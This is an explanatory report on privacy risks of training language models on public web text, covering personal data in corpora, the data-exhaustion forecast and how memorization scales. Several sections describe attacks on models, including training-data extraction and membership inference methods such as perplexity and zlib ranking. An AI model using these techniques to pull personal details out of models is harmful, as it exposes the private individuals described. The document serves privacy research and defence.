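# Privacy risks of training language models on most of the world's public text

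## What personal text do language models train on, and what counts as a leak?

A language model is a program that predicts text by computing how probable each possible next word is, given the words before it. Developers train these programs on very large collections of writing, much of it copied from the public web, and some of that writing is about identifiable people. A model can store passages from its training text and later output them, including names and phone numbers.

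The best-known early case involves GPT-2, an OpenAI model. When researchers gave it a short snippet of web text, it continued with one man's work address, email address, phone number and fax number, all accurate. *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) calls him Peter W. He had put the details online as the contact for a software project, and a search found them on only six web pages.

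GPT-2 reads and writes text as tokens, units that average about 0.8 of an English word. Its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. During pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a passage, and its parameters shift slightly each time to make the real next token more probable. Fine-tuning, on a smaller, chosen dataset, comes later. OpenAI built GPT-2's corpus, the whole collection of training text, by following links posted on Reddit. With duplicate documents removed, the corpus came to 40 gigabytes, and training ran for about 12 epochs, or full passes over it. Many later corpora are far larger and start from the archives of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies much of the web and publishes the results.

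*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that a model can store individual passages word for word even if, on average, it predicts its training text only slightly better than new text. For GPT-2 the difference was about 10%, and many people had assumed that such a model would leak very little. The researchers generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each from GPT-2, picked out 1,800 that looked likely to be memorised, and searched the web for matching text. OpenAI then checked the candidates against the training data and 604 of the 1,800 contained verbatim copies. Most were harmless, such as news headlines, error logs and software licences, but 46 named individuals outside the news, and 32 held contact details, half of them for private individuals and half for businesses. This one-in-three rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, because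 the researchers had selected samples that looked memorised. Wallace and colleagues estimate that at least 0.1% of GPT-2's overall output contains long copied strings, which they consider a very conservative figure.

### Personal data in web corpora

European law defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. Audits of corpora usually count a narrower category, personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, addresses and phone numbers. Much of it follows patterns that software can search for.

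Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, ran such a search on the Pile, a published corpus of 383 billion tokens from web pages, research papers, patents, subtitles and other text. They checked a sample of the hits by hand and used the share that were real to correct the totals. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an earlier audit of ten corpora, also gives estimates for the Pile.

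| Identifier in the Pile | Subramani and colleagues: flagged | Subramani and colleagues: estimated real | *What's In My Big Data?*: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 19.8 million |
| IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 4 million |
| Phone numbers | 1.3 million | 0.28 million | 38 million |

The two audits roughly agree on email and IP addresses but differ by a factor of more than 130 on phone numbers. Phone numbers are hard to detect because almost any run of ten digits can look like one. For example, 2147483647, a common constant in programming, begins with a Dallas area code. When Subramani and colleagues rechecked the older software's phone hits on the Pile, almost none were real. That makes the 2023 audit's largest figure, 4 billion phone numbers in a corpus of English web pages called mC4-en,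 hard to trust. Its estimate of about 200 million email addresses in the same corpus seems more reliable, since 92% of the email hits in a hand-checked sample were correct. The 2026 totals leave out whatever the software failed to flag.

A page can also expose someone without containing contact details. In *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models*, Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara (2026) searched 2.61 million Japanese web pages from Common Crawl for facts that Japanese law singles out for special care, such as illness, disability and criminal record. Of these pages, 1.06 million contained a person's name. Two small language models checked the pages with names, and both flagged 2,373 of them. A larger model rechecked those and confirmed 1,216. The most common subjects were medical history (377 pages) and disability (316).

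The true number is probably several times higher. One of the small models flagged 72,262 pages. The researchers read 100 of them and found such facts in 11, which suggests that about 8,000 of the flagged pages contain them. That is only 0.3% of the sample, but the same rate across the full corpus of 184 million pages would give more than half a million. Common cleaning methods are not designed to remove this material. Minamoto and colleagues cite Dolma, a large open corpus whose curators filtered it for PII using text patterns, which can catch phone numbers but will miss a sentence about a named person's cancer.

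The fullest evidence on what automatic filtering misses comes from CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images. It is mainly used to train image models, but it is relevant here because its curators also drew on Common Crawl, using archives from 2014 to 2022. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million image-text pairs, and found credit cards with security codes, driver's licences, passports and children's birth certificates. In 142 samples, a full name appeared with the person's religion, race or sexual orientation. A keyword search also found 805 images of genuine-looking résumés, some of which disclosed a disability or the birth dates of the applicant's children. The researchers could match 168 of the résumés to a person's public profile, which suggests that the whole dataset contains between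 136,000 and 200,000 matchable résumés.

CommonPool's curators used software to detect faces, and the default download settings blur the faces it found. Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector over 100,000 images and examined the 1,445 in which it detected a face but the original software had detected none. Real people appeared in 854 of them, which implies that 100 to 119 million images across the dataset contain unblurred faces, although most of those faces are very small. The text tools also flagged harmless text as personal data. A widely used PII detector reported 1.3 million names in the sample's captions, but inspection showed that many of its detections were false. Nobody can check the output by hand at this scale, so a curator who relies on these tools will delete harmless text and still leave much personal data in place.

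### Three kinds of leak

Personal data in a corpus counts as leaked only when someone can learn it from the model. This can happen in three main ways.

**Extraction** means getting a model to output text from its training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that much of the later research relies on. A string *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the model outputs exactly *s* when given only the *k* tokens that come just before *s* somewhere in its training data. The definition assumes greedy decoding, which means always taking the token that the model rates most probable. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

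Researchers still commonly measure memorization this way. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) uses the same test to examine whether the result changes when other text comes before the prompt. Subramani and colleagues applied a version of the test to the 483 identifiers they had confirmed by hand. They prompted a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile with up to 80 of the tokens preceding each identifier, and it reproduced 13.6% of the identifiers exactly.

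The test can count too much or too little. Whoever runs it already has the training text and can supply the perfect prompt, so it can reveal passages that an outsider would never find. It also counts only exact copies, while *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists definitions that include close paraphrases. And it counts some continuations that are just easy to guess. Memorization is the storage of information about a specific training text beyond what general patterns would let the model predict. The strict way to establish it is to train a second model without the passage and compare the two, which is far too expensive to do for every passage. Carlini and colleagues used a cheaper check in the 2022 paper. They gave passages from the Pile to GPT-2, which had trained on a different corpus, and it completed about 6% of them. A model of similar size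 that had trained on the Pile completed 40%. The sample deliberately favoured passages that occur many times in the corpus, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone.

A model trained on millions of email addresses can easily make up a plausible new one, which doesn't expose anyone's training data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) therefore counts an address as leaked only if it matches one of 86,689 addresses found in both the Enron emails and the Pile's version of them. The Enron emails are a public collection of about half a million messages from a failed energy company.

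**Membership inference** means working out whether a particular text was in the training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model only on the records of patients with one disease. Anyone who can show that a woman's record was among them learns her diagnosis, even if the model never outputs any of it. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, consider such attacks especially serious for clinical models.

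The attack works because models tend to assign higher probability to text they have trained on. A common measure is perplexity, which is *e* raised to the negative of the average logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to each token. Low perplexity means that the text was easy for the model to predict, but repetitive text also has low perplexity, whether or not the model trained on it. This was a problem in the GPT-2 study, where Carlini and colleagues used membership inference to pick likely copies of training text out of the generated samples. Among samples that GPT-2 had written without a prompt, ranking by perplexity alone yielded 9 real copies per 100 inspected. They also ranked samples by comparing perplexity with how far zlib, an ordinary file-compression program, could shrink the same text. Because zlib compresses repetitive text very well, text that has low perplexity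 but compresses poorly is more likely to be a copy. Ranking the samples this way yielded 59 real copies per 100.

**Inference of unstated facts** can expose private information without copying any text. In an example from Brown and colleagues, Alice texts her friend Bob that she is getting divorced, and Bob replies with a question about custody of her children. Bob's reply reveals the divorce even if Alice's message is deleted. Hong and colleagues cite a well-known case from before language models, in which the retailer Target identified a teenager's pregnancy from her purchases. A language model can draw such conclusions from text that a user pastes in, even about a person who appears nowhere in its training corpus, so cleaning the corpus does little to prevent them.

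### Is there anything private about public text?

Peter W's details were on the open web, as was the rest of GPT-2's training text, but Brown and colleagues argue that accessible text may not be intended for the public. Other people sometimes post someone's home address to harass them, leak their private messages, or release their email during legal proceedings. In one of the Enron emails, an employee passes on his wife's social security number to arrange her insurance, although she did not work for the company. People also post things publicly by mistake or delete them later, and a model already trained on the earlier version becomes an unintended archive of it.

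The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed the theory of privacy behind these examples, called contextual integrity. It holds that the norms of the setting in which someone shared information still apply when it is passed on. Whether passing it on is acceptable depends on whom the information concerns, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it was shared. A change in any one of these can turn an acceptable disclosure into a violation. Peter W published his number for people with questions about some software, so a customer-service chatbot that recited it to a stranger would be moving it into a different setting. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that its writers explicitly meant for public use. They admit that separating such text from the rest of the web would be hard.

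Other researchers accept training on personal information that is already public. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), a paper on training medical models with web text, acknowledges that its corpora may contain individuals' health information, notes that all of it is already publicly accessible, and leaves the raw text unchanged. The GPT-2 study offers some support for this position. Carlini and colleagues point out that every passage they extracted was also relatively easy to find by searching the web. For someone who wants Peter W's phone number, a search engine is quicker than a language model and less likely to get a digit wrong.

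This argument works well for details that a person still publishes and wants strangers to find, but it is much weaker elsewhere. Wallace and colleagues note that a search engine presents personal data in a clear context, as a search result, whereas a model can blend it into something new. GPT-2 produced a news story about a real murder that named the victim of a different murder as the killer. It also invented a chat between two real users whose names appeared only twice on the web, both times in private logs leaked during a harassment campaign. Datasets also don't keep up with deletions. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample of CommonPool in April 2025, two years after its release, 21.4% of the image links no longer worked, but all the captions were still there. The added harm is therefore close to nothing for a company's switchboard number, but it could be considerable for a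 leaked chat log or a post that its writer has since deleted.

The concern about training on ever more of the web rests on three claims: public human-written text is running short, so developers will soon be training on most of what exists; training at that scale increases memorization and leakage; and releasing the resulting models therefore exposes the people the text describes. Any one of these claims could be wrong even if the other two are right. Developers may find enough text elsewhere. A model can store only a limited number of bits about its training data, so a larger corpus might leave less room for any one passage. And some of what a model has stored may be inaccessible to anyone who lacks the right prompt.

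## Is public human-written text running out?

The claim that developers will soon be training on most public text rests largely on one forecast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, first made it in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) and rewrote the paper in 2024 with a new method. In the current version, Epoch AI expects a single training run to use up the supply in about 2028. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still cites the forecast for the view that the best public text will run out within a few years.

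Epoch AI's forecast compares the stock of public text, meaning the number of tokens of human-written text that anyone can reach on the web, with the size of the largest training corpora. The corpora have been growing much faster than the stock, and Epoch AI considers text to have run out in the year when the largest corpora match the stock in size.

### How much text is there?

Nobody has a full list of web pages, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of Google's index. They searched for 100 words, from common to rare, and recorded how many results Google reported for each. They then compared these counts with the share of pages containing each word in RefinedWeb, a large cleaned collection of web pages. If a word occurs on one page in a thousand in RefinedWeb and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Estimates from the 100 words varied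 widely, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

An average page in Common Crawl contains about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. This gives:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The paper's estimate is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. This is higher than the simple product, probably because the researchers simulated the full range of each input, and some of the ranges are lopsided (a token could take anywhere from 2 to 5 bytes). The method counts text page by page, so a passage that appears on fifty pages can be counted fifty times.

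Much of this text is not worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues conclude that developers can use between 10% and 40% of web text without much loss of performance. One study they cite got its best results after cutting raw Common Crawl text to a tenth of its size.

Developers can also train on the same text more than once. An earlier study by Muennighoff and colleagues estimated that repeated passes can at best be worth 3 to 15 times as much text as a single pass. Villalobos and colleagues lower the upper limit to 5, because reaching 15 would take far more passes than developers normally run. The middle two rows of this table multiply the ranges together.

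| Step | Trillions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Raw text on the indexed web | 510 (130 to 2,100) |
| After keeping 10% to 40% for quality | about 50 to 200 |
| After counting repeated training as worth 3 to 5 times the text | about 150 to 1,000 |
| Epoch AI's published "effective stock" | 300 or 400 |

A summary post by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), which has the same title as the paper, estimates the stock of public human-written text at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The paper estimates that the stock will be about 400 trillion tokens when the text runs out, and assumes that it grows by 0 to 10% a year, which could explain the difference.

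The effective stock of 300 trillion tokens counts text again each time it is repeated in training. If a fifth of the raw text is good enough to use, there are about 100 trillion unique tokens, and repetition supplies the rest. A developer who doesn't repeat text will therefore run short well before the forecast year. Even using the whole effective stock would mean training on only 10% to 40% of the text on the indexed web. When people in this debate speak of training on most public text, they mean most of the text that passes a quality filter.

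The total is also unevenly divided among languages. English accounts for about 45% of the pages in Common Crawl. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). If its share of tokens is the same, there are fewer than 7 trillion Chinese tokens before any filtering. The Chinese government now has a 2028 plan to build national AI datasets.

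### How fast are developers using it?

Epoch AI projects demand for training text in two ways and gives them equal weight. The simpler projection extends the historical trend in dataset size, which grew by a factor of 2.4 a year across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, with a 95% interval from about 1.9 to 3.0. The largest corpora in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens.

The other projection starts from computing power. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about *C* = 6*ND* arithmetic operations. Hoffmann and colleagues had found in 2022 that a fixed amount of computation produces the best model when *D* is about 20 times *N*. Replacing *N* with *D*/20 gives *C* = 6*D*²/20, and therefore:

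*D* = √(20*C*/6)

The amount of text needed grows with the square root of computing power, so a developer with 100 times the computing power needs only 10 times the text. In the forecast, demand for text catches up with supply when the largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. For a run of that size, the formula gives about 410 trillion tokens, which agrees with the paper's effective stock. The model trained in that run would have about 20 trillion parameters.

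The median year for this is 2028, and the summary post gives an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. These dates assume that developers follow the recommended ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Many instead train a smaller model on more text, because smaller models cost less to run. Epoch AI calls this overtraining. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter, about 11 times the recommended ratio.

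With computing power held fixed, raising the ratio fivefold requires √5 times as much text, or about 2.2 times. That is roughly one year's growth, so the post moves the date from 2028 to 2027. Raising the ratio 100-fold requires ten times as much text, and the date moves to 2025.

That year has passed, and no disclosed corpus has come near 300 trillion tokens, so the extreme case did not happen. Developers do overtrain small models heavily. Alibaba trained its smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter. But it used the same corpus to train a model nearly 400 times that size, so the small model required no extra text.

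### Has the trend held?

Growth of 2.4 times a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would give about 58 trillion in 2026. The disclosed figures are lower. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens. The larger of its two models, V4-Pro, trained on 33 trillion, or about one pass through that corpus. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* trained on more than 35 trillion.

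Both are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the parameters and anyone can run and keep a copy. The table adds figures from *Kimi K2* (2025), *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a personal list of open-weight models last updated in February 2026.

| Model | Year of release or report | Pretraining tokens (trillions) | Source |
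|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 14.8 | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 2025 | about 40 | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 2025 | 36 | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 2025 | 15.5 | *Kimi K2* |
| LongCat-Flash (Meituan) | 2025 | more than 20 | *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | 2026 | 28.5 | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
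| Nemotron 3 Super (NVIDIA) | 2026 | 25 | *Nemotron 3 Super* |
| MiniMax-M2 | 2026 | 29.2 (two phases) | *The MiniMax-M2 Series* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | 2026 | more than 35 | Meituan |

The largest token count in the table dates from April 2025, and no 2026 model clearly exceeds it. At the lowest growth rate in Epoch AI's interval, training sets would have reached about 35 trillion tokens by now, so the disclosed corpora are within the forecast, at its slow end. DeepSeek's training runs grew from 14.8 trillion to 33 trillion tokens in roughly a year and a half, a factor of about 1.7 per year.

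If corpora grow from 33 trillion tokens at the original rate of 2.4 times a year, they will reach 300 trillion around the start of 2029, or in late 2030 at DeepSeek's slower pace. Both dates fall inside Epoch AI's range. The roughly 100 trillion unique usable tokens would run out sooner, in 2027 or 2028, although the 100 trillion estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens equal about a third of the unique usable text and about 6% of the raw text on the indexed web.

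Even these shares are probably too high, since the token counts include more than human-written text. Arcee's Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens, and its dataset included over 8 trillion tokens of AI-generated text. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 added 15 trillion tokens to Kimi K2's training, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that these included other media as well as text. Token counts are also not fully comparable between models, because models split text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026) reports training on 12.5 trillion tokens but notes that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion under the other methods it compared.

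More importantly, the table omits the strongest models. Closed models take the top four places in a September 2026 ranking in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Epoch AI faced the same problem in 2024, because OpenAI and Google had not reported dataset sizes for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Villalobos and colleagues worked backwards from an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ operations and got about 13 trillion tokens, close to the largest open corpora of the time. A similar estimate for today's closed models would be less certain because it depends on how far their developers overtrain. One of them could have a corpus of 58 trillion tokens, exactly on trend, without outsiders knowing.

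Open-weight developers don't say much about their training text either. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI. NVIDIA, which hosts DeepSeek-V4-Pro, lists the collection method for the model's training data as "Undisclosed". An outsider can learn that the model was trained on 33 trillion tokens, but not how many came from public pages or how many were written by people.

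### Text that developers may no longer copy

The forecast includes text whether or not its owners permit AI training. Websites can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically, to stay away from some or all of their pages. Their terms of service can also forbid copying. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group, tracked both kinds of restriction across 14,000 web domains in *Consent in Crisis* (2024). In C4, a widely used corpus of English web pages, new restrictions put at least 5% of tokens off limits in a single year, from 2023 to 2024. Among tokens from its most important and actively maintained sources, the share was at least 28%. Terms of service restricted 45% of the corpus. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default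 for new customers.

If developers obeyed all of these restrictions and lost 45% of the stock, Epoch AI's date would move only about eight months earlier, assuming demand grows 2.4 times a year. The loss of quality could matter more, because the restrictions are concentrated among the well-maintained sites. Blocking crawlers also gives limited privacy protection because, like deleting a post, it does not remove the copies that crawlers have already made, and a crawler can ignore a robots.txt file.

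### Ways around the limit

Villalobos and colleagues conclude that developers will probably overcome a shortage of public text, and the history of their forecast gives some reason to agree. In 2022 they predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They assumed that about half of such text had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers, which put the supply at about 10 trillion tokens. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web text can work better than curated text, which made the estimate five times larger. They also found that models can train on the same text several times without much harm, which multiplied the estimate by a further 2 to 5. The estimate rose because developers had learned to use more of the web, which had not itself grown much, and they may do so again.

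**Synthetic data**, meaning text that models generate, is the most widely used substitute. Models can produce plenty of it. OpenAI's were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Its quality is less certain. If each generation of models trains on the output of the one before, the text becomes steadily more uniform and less realistic, a failure known as model collapse. DeepSeek filters mass-produced pages out of its web text to reduce this risk. Mixing generated text with human text also helps, and generated data has worked well in fields such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. But according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), it is unclear how far generated material can be used to pretrain the next leading models.

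Developers already use synthetic text on a large scale. Synthetic text and rewritten web pages made up 55% of the training mixture for Phi-4, a 2024 Microsoft model trained on 10 trillion tokens. The company Pleias trained two models entirely on synthetic text derived from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, which yielded 200 billion tokens, or about 4 million per article. Both models are tiny, with 56 million and 321 million parameters, so they are weak evidence about what would happen at the scale of V4-Pro.

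Much synthetic text is reworded human text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) surveys the methods, which include paraphrasing whole documents and rewriting them as textbooks. Some researchers work on keeping the new version faithful to the original. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA applied five prompts to better-quality pages from 110 Common Crawl archives and obtained 2.1 trillion tokens. A faithful rewrite of a page about a named person's illness will still name the person and the illness, and five prompts could produce five versions of it. Rewriting therefore adds tokens without removing anyone from the corpus. Generated mathematics problems, however, need not describe any real person.

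**Other media** offer less training data than their size suggests. Villalobos and colleagues count an image or a second of video as about 30 tokens of text. They estimate that there are 300 trillion tokens' worth of images and 1,350 trillion of video, and conclude that neither would change the forecast much. The video figure looks too low. The paper assumes that people have uploaded 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute for ten years, which at 30 tokens a second comes to about 280 trillion tokens, but it gives 100 trillion for YouTube. Correcting this would roughly triple the video total, to about 4,000 trillion. Even if all of that were as useful as text, demand growing 2.4 times a year would use it up in about two and a half years.

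Printed books are another source outside the web. 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are buying up old books in bulk"), a Chinese report from July 2026, describes single orders of 1,000 to a million books and says that booksellers' sales rose fivefold within months. Villalobos and colleagues measured a sample of books that averaged about 140,000 tokens each. A million such books would provide 0.14 trillion tokens, less than half a percent of what V4-Pro trained on, so the buyers presumably want quality more than volume. Paying people to write is even less practical. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day could produce 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Closed platforms and private messages hold far more text, but Epoch AI estimates that using all of it would delay the limit by only about a year and a half.

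**Data efficiency** means learning more from each token. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Some of that gain comes from better use of text, but nobody knows how much. The newer *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation* describes ordinary next-token prediction as an inefficient way to learn from limited text. One alternative it discusses trains two models on the same passages, one reading forwards and the other backwards, and rewards them for agreeing on each token. If such methods work at full scale, developers could keep improving models without a larger corpus.

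Developers could also keep the corpus fixed and enlarge the model. Epoch AI calls this undertraining, because the model gets less text than the recommended 20 tokens per parameter. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that, with 300 trillion tokens of text, larger models could deliver as much improvement as a hundredfold increase in computing power with unlimited text. This would take 100 to 1,000 times more computing power, and progress would slow but continue for another three to six years. By then the largest models would have far more parameters in which to store the same text.

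## Does training on more text make a model memorize more?

"Memorizes more" may mean that a model has stored more training text in total, that it has stored a larger share of its corpus, or that a single record is at greater risk, such as when someone is more likely to be able to extract a particular person's phone number. One of these can rise while another falls. Suppose one model trains on a billion passages and memorizes 10 million of them, while a larger model trains on five billion and memorizes 20 million. The total has doubled, but the share has fallen from 1% to 0.4%. A typical passage that appears in both corpora is probably safer in the larger model.

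Developers usually enlarge the model and the corpus together, so memorization caused by a larger model can easily be mistaken for an effect of more text. Separating the effects of model size and corpus size requires experiments that vary one and hold the other fixed.

### Larger models memorize more of the same text

In 2022 Carlini and colleagues measured how model size affects memorization in the GPT-Neo family, four models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters. They prompted each model with text from the Pile, its training data, and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of passages completed by 19 percentage points, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted the results almost perfectly. GPT-2 models, which had not trained on the Pile, did not improve with size on the same prompts, so the larger GPT-Neo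 models had memorized more of the Pile and were not just better at predicting text in general.

The 19 points apply to the study's sample, which favored repeated text by taking equal numbers of passages from bands ranging from two copies to about 900. The percentages are therefore much higher than they would be for typical text. The study estimates that the 6-billion-parameter model had memorized at least 1% of the whole corpus.

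Repetition and prompt length also had large effects. The models rarely reproduced passages that appeared only a few times in the training data, and the success rate rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies. The largest model completed 33% of the sample when given 50 tokens of prompt and 65% when given 450. Some memorized text can therefore be extracted only by someone who already has a long stretch of the original.

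All four models trained on the Pile, so the study shows an effect of model size but can't show what a larger corpus does. The paper's warning that memorization will probably get worse as models grow refers to parameter count. Even that trend must level off at some point, since a line extended from the 1.3-billion-parameter model's 40% would reach 100% at about 1.9 trillion parameters.

*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) compares several newer model families and finds a similar, nearly log-linear rise in memorization with model size. The share of sequences memorized was highest for StarCoder, at nearly 10%, and lowest for OLMo1, which had trained on a larger corpus. But for models trained on 6 trillion tokens, the share stayed close enough to that of earlier models that the total number of memorized sequences rose. The families also differ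 in training methods and data cleaning, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to corpus size.

### How much can a model hold?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the total in bits. Their method relies on a link between prediction and compression: if a model gives a text probability *p*, a compression program that uses the model can encode the text in about −log₂ *p* bits. They compare the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of language. What they call unintended memorization is the number of bits that the trained model saves beyond what the reference model already saves:

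unintended memorization of *x* = log₂ (max(*p*model, *p*reference) ÷ *p*reference)

Suppose the reference model can only guess a ten-digit phone number, with a probability of one in 10 billion, or about 33 bits. If the trained model gives the number a probability of one half, or 1 bit, it has memorized about 32 bits. If both models can work out the answer to a sum, the measure is zero, even if the sum appeared in the trained model's data. The measure therefore avoids a weakness of extraction tests, which count easy guesses as memorization.

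To measure how much a model can memorize, Morris and colleagues trained small models, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. Each token was chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities and so carried 11 bits, which made each 64-token string 704 bits. The models memorized small sets of strings completely, but as the sets grew, the total amount memorized levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, the model's capacity. A model with 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 strings. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

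The researchers then repeated the experiment with deduplicated web text. For a model of fixed size, total unintended memorization again rose until the model was full, but then fell as the corpus grew further. They attribute the fall to the model running out of room for individual passages and having to store patterns that many passages share.

Other estimates of capacity are lower, partly because they depend on how often the model sees each item. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, cite work by Allen-Zhu and Li that found about 2 bits per parameter when a model saw each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, got between 0.5 and 1 bit per parameter. The models in the random-string experiments also saw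 their data many times. They trained for a million steps on 2,048 strings at a time, so they saw each string in a set of 8 million about 256 times, and they still did not reach capacity. A large language model that trains on its corpus once probably stores much less than 3.6 bits per parameter.

Basareh and colleagues argue that the usual estimates of model capacity are too low. They trained one-layer models on up to 49,920 random facts in the form (Paris, capital of, France), showed each model every fact up to 40,000 times, and searched for the best training settings. The width a model needed to recall every fact grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, whereas earlier studies had found that capacity grows in proportion to parameters. However, their parameter counts leave out the embedding table, which has a row of parameters for every item in the vocabulary. The vocabulary grew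 with the number of facts, so the table did too. With the table included, total parameters grow at least roughly in proportion to the facts. The result is therefore weak evidence that large models can hold far more than 3.6 bits per parameter.

### More text makes the average passage harder to detect

Morris and colleagues also tested how well membership inference works as the corpus grows. Their attack labels a passage as training data if the model's loss on it (the logarithm of perplexity) falls below a cutoff. They scored the attack with F1, which combines the share of those labels that are correct with the share of training passages the attack finds. In this test, a perfect score is 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

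They fitted a formula to results from small models and used it to choose dataset sizes predicted to give two larger models F1 scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55. The first column of this table shows training tokens per parameter, which is the number of 64-token passages multiplied by 64 and divided by the number of parameters.

| Unique tokens per parameter | Predicted F1 | Observed F1, 1.5 billion parameters | Observed F1, 124 million parameters |
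|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The predictions were accurate at both ends of the range but too high in the middle, by up to nine points for the smaller model. For both models, training on about nine times as much text reduced the attack from near-perfect to barely better than chance.

The printed formula appears to contain a mistake. It uses the ratio of capacity to dataset size, and with the fitted constants this makes F1 approach 1 as the dataset becomes infinite, although the paper gives the limit as 0.5. Turning the ratio upside down produces the right limit and also matches the relative sizes of the three datasets. Written in terms of *t*, the number of unique tokens per parameter, the corrected formula is approximately:

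F1 ≈ ½ × [1 + 1.34 σ(1.13 − 0.52*t*)], where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

This gives 0.50 at 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. Morris and colleagues conclude that their attack cannot work on the average passage in a modern language model's training data, because developers now train on 100 or more tokens per parameter. Extraction declined too. With enough deduplicated text, the models completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen, so the remaining successes were guesses.

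A stronger attack does somewhat better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained 128 extra models on random halves of a pool of web text. For any passage, they could then check whether the target model's loss was more like that of the models trained on the passage or that of the models not trained on it. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training passage above a random outside one, which is again 0.5 by chance. Against models trained for a single pass at 20 tokens per parameter, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. The formula for the simpler attack implies almost no signal for such models.

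In the same experiment, Hayes and colleagues also tested what happens when text and parameters grow together. The target models ranged from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each with a corpus in proportion. The researchers expected the success rate to stay flat, but it fluctuated, peaking at 0.699 for the 85-million-parameter model and falling to 0.553 for the 1-billion-parameter model. The results are noisy, but they don't suggest that the risk to an average record rises when text and parameters grow at the same rate.

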